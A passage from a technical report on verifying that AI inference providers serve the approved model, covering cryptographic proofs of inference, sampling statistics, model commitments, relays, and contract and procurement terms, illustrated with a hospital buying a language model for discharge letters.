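FlashProve-Next draws its samples from three pools: the work of reading the input, the work of generating the reply, and the choice of each token. By default it takes 105 from each, or 315 in all. If at least half of a pool is wrong, each sample has at most an even chance of missing the problem. A dishonest provider could keep remaking its record until it got a lucky set of samples, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service:

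2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

The chance that any of the attempts succeeds is less than one in two trillion. In another version, the customer supplies a random number after the provider has committed to its record, which makes retrying much harder. Song then needs only 153 samples for a failure chance of about one in a million.

#### What the default thresholds leave out

Song sets both the computation and token thresholds at 0.5, so the guarantee applies only when at least half of a pool is wrong. A provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response without breaching the guarantee. Song says that such responses can still be accepted.

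Cheating on that scale would still be risky, since one bad sample is enough to invalidate a proof. Smaller changes are more likely to go undetected. If 1% of a pool is wrong, all 105 samples miss it about 35% of the time. If 10% is wrong, they miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, which may not deter a provider that can retry easily. Small changes matter greatly in a claim summary, where changing a single token could turn "covered" into "excluded".

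Song chose a threshold of 0.5 because the usual ways of saving money affect nearly all of the computation. In tests on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, substituting another model, a 4-bit copy or an 8-bit copy made all of the computation count as wrong. Tests based on outputs alone detect 8-bit copies much less clearly. A customer can pay for more samples to get a tighter guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 requires 2,073 samples and makes proving about 6.6 times as expensive.

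Long documents leave another gap, because a model reading 32,000 tokens gives most of them very little weight at any moment, and a provider could skip some of these without exceeding the rounding limits. Song estimates that this could save at most 33% to 37% of the computation if the server records one extra number at each step, and more if it does not. The estimate assumes the provider somehow knows in advance which tokens matter least.

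#### The largest runs so far

The largest model Song has tested with a full set of samples is Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. A proof with 315 samples took about 65 minutes on a consumer graphics card, for a response that took 3.84 seconds to generate. The proof was 150 megabytes and took 12 seconds to check. A newer version with 153 samples took nine and a half minutes on a more powerful card, about 103 times as long as generating the response. Its proof was 8 megabytes. Song has not yet fully proved that this faster version keeps the weights hidden.

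Song also proved a whole response from Qwen3-4B, but with only six samples. If that means two from each pool, they would have a one-in-four chance of missing the errors in a pool that was half wrong. A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B covered only 64 pieces of matrix multiplication and did not link them to the server's response. These runs show that the parts work together on small models, but nobody has yet used the method to prove a full response from a model as large as those most businesses buy.

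Recording the computation also slows the server. With Qwen3-4B, throughput fell by about 1% for one short request at a time and by 13% for eight long ones.

SLP had already applied sampling to a larger model, Llama 2 70B. It proved 5 of the model's 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds, according to Song, but it used a whole-number version of the model and did not hide the weights.

### A lighter check with a weaker guarantee

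*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) presents a scheme that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, though its proofs are moderately larger. It does this by dropping the proof machinery and opening a few of the model's internal values for inspection.

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. The provider commits to the value of every unit. The insurer then picks an output unit at random and asks for its value, the values that fed into it, and the weights between them. It checks the weights against a commitment to the correct model. If the inputs are 4, 1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, the sum is 7. If the function leaves positive numbers unchanged, the unit's value should also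 be 7, and a provider that had committed to 9 would fail the check.

The insurer then picks one of the three inputs at random, checks it in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the request. Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking single units anywhere in the network, but the differences between two models appeared mostly in the later layers, so many of those checks passed when they should have failed. A path from the output to the request always crosses the later layers, and it ends at the request, which the insurer already knows.

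The guarantee is that the check will catch a provider whose model behaves substantially differently from the approved one. This is based on experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, not on a mathematical proof that cheating is infeasible. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several natural strategies for forging a set of values that would pass, and all failed, but a cleverer forgery might succeed. The guarantee also may not cover a good 8-bit copy, which behaves almost the same as the original.

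The scheme reveals some weights and internal values, which rules it out for most closed models but doesn't matter for the insurer's model. It suits a customer that makes many requests and can penalise a provider it catches, because each extra check raises the chance of detection.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two providers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation until only one step is left, and checks only that step. A calculation of a million steps would take about 20 rounds. The insurer could use this method for an important claim by sending the claim to two hosts of the same model.

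### From the commitment to the approved model

All of these proofs tie a response to a commitment, but none shows that the provider committed to the model the insurer approved. If the provider commits to a 4-bit copy of that model on the first day and uses it for every summary, every proof will be valid. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can supply valid proofs for a model that falls well short of the one it advertises.

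For an open-weight model, the insurer can calculate the commitment from its own copy of the approved files and compare it with the provider's. This is simple with NanoZK, whose commitment to the weights is a Merkle root, much like the one Tinfoil uses to check files as they load. FlashProve-Next mixes secret random values into its commitment, so the provider would have to share those values with the insurer or an auditor. It would be more convenient if the model's maker calculated the commitment once and signed it along with the weights, so that every customer could use it to check the provider's.

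The FlashProve demonstration uses a third party's 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick, so a proof would tie a response to that copy and not to the weights Meta released. An insurer that had approved Meta's original would still need evidence that the copy was faithful, such as an independent rebuild.

A customer of a closed model has no weight files to check against the commitment. If it records the commitment during acceptance tests, it can later confirm that the weights have not changed, as with the enclave audits. It must still trust the maker that these are the weights used in the published tests, unless an auditor with access to the weights calculates the commitment independently.

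If a commitment also covers the system prompt, as FlashProve-Next's does, it would expose an engineer's unapproved edit to the prompt, because the provider would have to publish a new commitment before it could prove any more responses. Attestation can also expose such an edit. The insurer should therefore require every change notice to include the new commitment, and set its software to reject proofs against any commitment the insurer has not approved.

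## Combining the controls in one supply arrangement

Suppose a hospital approves a language model for drafting discharge letters and sends it 100,000 requests a day. The hospital can buy access to an open-weight model from a third-party host, to a closed model directly from its maker, or to the same closed model through a relay. This choice largely determines which controls the hospital can use.

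### Three ways to buy the model

With an open-weight model, the hospital can download the approved weights, keep a trusted copy, and run output tests on its own. To recompute individual letters, it also needs the seeds and exact settings from the host. Attestation requires suitable hardware. The hospital should run the trusted copy itself if it can, because an outside auditor who recomputes letters will see patients' records.

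A hospital that buys a closed model from its maker has no independent reference to compare it against. It can store a baseline on the day of approval, test for later changes, and save the model field and usage record with each letter. It can get attestation, or a proof tied to a commitment, only if the maker offers it.

A hospital that uses a relay can open a small direct account with the maker and compare the two services. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), classifying a relay's ordinary replies costs nothing but misses disguised substitutes. Special test prompts are harder to evade, but a relay can recognise them. The paper's own method, LINEUP, needs no special prompts and uses official replies as references. An audit that uses four official replies for each of four conversation turns takes 16 calls to the maker. A good result clears the relay of substitution, but the hospital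 still has to trust the maker.

| | Open-weight model on a host | Closed model from its maker | Closed model through a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main controls | Signed files, output tests, recomputation, attestation | Response fields, change notices, the hospital's own baseline | Comparison with the maker's endpoint, signed receipts, an attested router |
| Who must cooperate | Nobody for output tests; the host for recomputation and attestation | Nobody for the baseline; the maker for everything else | Nobody for the comparison; the relay for an attested router; the maker for receipts signed at the source |
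| Smaller model answers everything | Output test | Baseline test, if the swap came after approval | Output test against the maker's endpoint |
| Quantised copy | Recomputation or attestation | Baseline test may show a change, but not its cause | Baseline test, for changes on the maker's servers; the relay has no weights to quantise |
| Changed system prompt | Recomputation with the approved prompt, or attestation that covers the prompt | Baseline test, if the new prompt affects the test answers | Signed receipt, if the relay made the change |
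| 2% of requests misrouted | Recomputation of a random sample, or attestation of every machine | Model field, if another model answered and the field names it | Attested router or signed receipts, if the relay misrouted them |
| Disclosed safety fallback | The host's label, which recomputation can confirm | Model field and usage record | The same fields, if the relay passes them on unaltered |

The hospital is most exposed to misrouting when it buys a closed model. If 2% of requests go to misconfigured servers running the right model, the model field will still be correct and a small daily baseline test will probably miss the fault. That is roughly what happened with Claude in August 2025.

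If the hospital has approved a fallback model, it should separate the letters labelled as that model's output and recompute them with that model's weights. Otherwise the check will flag them as substitutions.

### How many letters to check

Recomputation and cryptographic proofs can test one letter at a time, so the hospital can check a random sample. If a share *p* of letters comes from a substitute and the hospital checks *n* of them, its chance of catching at least one is:

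1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the host misroutes 2% of requests, or 2,000 a day, 149 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it misroutes 0.1%, or 100 a day, the hospital needs 2,995 checks for the same chance. The number of checks hardly depends on total traffic, so a clinic sending a tenth as many requests would need about as many. The hospital could spread the larger sample over a month, at 100 letters a day.

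Tests of averages need far more data. In the earlier example of two models that pick "7" at different rates, the hospital would need about 420,000 answers from each endpoint, more than four days of its entire traffic, to have an 80% chance of detecting a substitute that handled only 2% of requests.

Checking a sample of 149 letters would also cost only around a dollar at typical hosted prices, assuming each letter and its prompt total 2,000 tokens, or about 300,000 tokens for the sample. Proofs cost more. At the speed reported for FlashProve, proving 149 letters would take one H100 GPU about 45 minutes, and proving all 100,000 would take 21 of these GPUs a full day.

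#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a check never misses a substitute. If each check catches a substitute with probability *d*, the hospital must replace *p* with *p* × *d*. Guo and colleagues give the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that catches only 1% of the bad responses. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching one. In the worst case they measured, their own method caught 1.3% of responses computed at 8 bits. If such responses made up 2% of its letters, the hospital would need about 11,500 checks for the same 95% chance.

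The formula also leaves out false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 149 checks a day of an honest service would produce at least one alarm on about 78% of days. The hospital therefore can't treat a single failed letter as proof of a breach.

Finally, the provider must not be able to tell which responses the hospital will check. The hospital should send a seed with every request and pick its sample only after the letters arrive.

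The hospital should also pick individual letters rather than whole conversations, because a routing fault can affect a whole conversation, as Anthropic's often did. If 2% of conversations went entirely to the wrong server and the hospital checked 15 conversations of ten messages each, it would have only a 26% chance of catching an affected conversation, despite checking 150 messages.

On average, the daily sample of 149 would include about three of the 2,000 misrouted letters. The hospital would know that something was wrong but not which other patients were affected. A doctor with doubts about a particular letter would need that letter checked, so the host has to keep the evidence needed to check every letter.

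### Writing the evidence into the contract

If six of the 149 letters fail and the contract does not cover technical evidence, the host can reply that its terms allowed 8-bit weights, that the hospital used the wrong template, or that it has already deleted the logs. The hospital then has no agreed way to settle the question. Chauvin and colleagues faced this problem when none of the four providers they asked would explain a suspected change.

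A contract without a test, by contrast, gives the hospital a right to a refund but no way to detect a breach. A host could promise 16-bit weights and serve 8-bit ones, and the hospital might never find out, so it would never claim the refund.

For the open-weight model, the contract could combine the two as follows:

1. **Permitted configurations.** The host may use 16-bit weights, version 5 of the letter prompt and a temperature of 0.2. It may use a named 8-bit file after 14 days' notice.
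2. **Published digests.** The contract lists digests of the weights, prompt, template and settings. The host publishes new ones before any planned change.
3. **Access for tests.** The hospital may test the live service at any time, from ordinary accounts and without warning.
4. **Retained evidence.** The host keeps each request's seed, configuration and routing record for 90 days, and the hospital keeps the request and the letter.
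5. **Threshold for dispute.** Three failures among a day's 149 checks open a formal dispute, and the host has five working days to produce its records.
6. **Remedy.** The host restores the approved configuration, identifies every affected letter and pays for clinicians to review them. The hospital may suspend the service in the meantime and leave after a second confirmed breach.

The list of permitted configurations works like the one in CertClaim, whose developers point out that a false accusation "may end a contract or trigger legal forensics". *Contagious Fingerprints* adds that the measure should depend on what the contract specifies, with a test of how probable each reply is if it fixes the exact configuration and a classifier if it names only the model. The paper also advises auditors to keep the scoring method private.

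The threshold in the fifth term is one way to balance false disputes against missed faults. If one honest letter in 1,000 fails, an honest host would reach the threshold of three failures in a day about once every five or six years. A host that misrouted 2% of requests would reach it on about 57% of days, with about a 97% chance of a dispute within four days. A threshold of one failure would detect misrouting sooner, but an honest host would face a false dispute about once a week.

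Guo and colleagues suggest a similar rule for their own method. They would make 3,000 checks a day and tolerate up to three failures. At their estimated false-alarm rate, an honest provider would exceed this limit on fewer than one day in ten million. They calculate at least a 30% chance per day of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, and persistent cheating would almost certainly be detected within a month.

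The parties should also fix the number of checks in advance. An auditor who keeps testing until something fails will eventually accuse an honest host. Some statistical methods let the auditor stop at any time, but they can catch far fewer substitutes. In one comparison in *Contagious Fingerprints*, such a method caught 9% of substitutes, while an audit of fixed length caught 82%.

Keeping evidence can require little storage. A seed takes a few bytes. The fuller records that Guo and colleagues propose take about a kilobyte per token, so a provider generating 100,000 letters a day, each 500 tokens long, would need about 50 gigabytes for each day's records. The provider can delete the records after an agreed period if nobody has requested an audit.

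*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which proposes audits of language model bills, offers a useful procedure for disputes. An auditor picks bills at random after they are final, and a customer's complaint can also start an audit. A bill passes only if every check succeeds and the required evidence arrives by the deadline. If a check fails, the auditor records the first failed check and the reason. If evidence is missing, the audit is incomplete. The hospital's contract should give an incomplete audit the same consequences as a failed one, because otherwise a dishonest host could avoid those consequences by losing its logs.

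### Model makers that test hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests these hosts by sending each one 4,000 requests and comparing the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search program, in the same cases and whether each call follows the required format.

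The first measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of official calls that the host matched. Because the model's output is partly random, even repeated runs on Moonshot's own service do not match perfectly. For Kimi K2 Thinking, those runs scored about 76%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%.

In the results from 15 November 2025, 11 of 13 outside hosts and serving programs reached this mark for K2 Thinking. For an earlier model, K2 0905, the mark was 80%, and 12 of 14 reached it. Chutes failed the K2 Thinking test, calling tools 3,657 times compared with 1,958 for the official service. A host could also do well on one measure and badly on the other. With K2 0905, Groq scored only 69.52% for similarity but formatted every call correctly, while Together passed on similarity but got the format wrong in 28%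 of its calls.

A poor score is weak evidence of cheating. vLLM formatted only 76% of its K2 0905 calls correctly in Moonshot's test. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who tried to reproduce Moonshot's results also got very different ones at first. Moonshot attributes some failures to outdated software. It also says that its own service renames the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them, a step that other hosts would have to copy. The weights alone may not reproduce the official behaviour, so the hospital should ask the maker what its service does to each request.

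Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later K2.6 model, reports widespread differences between hosts. Wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. Moonshot's newer set of six tests starts by checking whether the host enforces the right settings. It also includes long mathematics problems, which can expose quantisation damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

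Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and helps the developers of serving programs fix faults. It relies on a public leaderboard to put pressure on hosts. A hospital could go further by requiring a minimum score in its contract. Tools such as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* let customers rerun the comparison. Moonshot has published half of the original test questions, so a host could prepare for those. The hospital would also need its own test cases, because a hosted model that calls tools correctly may still write poor discharge letters.

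### Purchasing terms and providers' objections

The US government's purchasing clause shows how such terms can change during negotiation. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required disclosure of "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale" for systems that use intermediate steps. It let the government keep the methods of its automated tests secret. It also required 30 days' notice before a contractor added another company to provide or run the AI system, notice that would have helped a customer buying through a relay. The draft did not require a digest of the weights, hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof.

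Sellers objected to the cost and to disclosing secrets. In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Government Procurement warned that the draft clause's requirements would drive companies out of the market and raise prices. It wrote that makers of commercial models generally do not disclose the models' internals, and that contractors "cannot compel them to do so". It also asked for an exemption from explaining routing decisions, because such requirements might not fit how many AI systems work.

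The point about compulsion is strong for relays, which have little power over a large model maker. The objection to routing records is weaker, because a server can easily log which model it called, even though explaining why a language model produced a given word is very hard. A digest or commitment can also identify weights without revealing them. The contract can therefore require the name and digest of the model that answered, without requiring an explanation of its output.

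GSA later relaxed several terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for cause. It is reasonable for the hospital to give the host the same chance, as long as the host also has to deal with the letters it has already sent.

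GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that small businesses may struggle to keep up with the notices when they build on a platform that its vendor often changes. Long notice periods could also delay an urgent security fix. The hospital could let its host make emergency repairs at once, provided the host publishes the new digests the same day and keeps the old version available for comparison.

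Attestation makes this trade-off harder, because the hospital's software will not connect to a server whose measurements it does not recognise. A security patch installed overnight could stop all discharge letters until someone approved it. If the attestation reports the weights and prompt separately from the serving software, the hospital could accept emergency software patches automatically for 24 hours and still block any change to the weights or prompt. During those hours it would trust the host's new serving software, so it should recompute a larger sample of letters.
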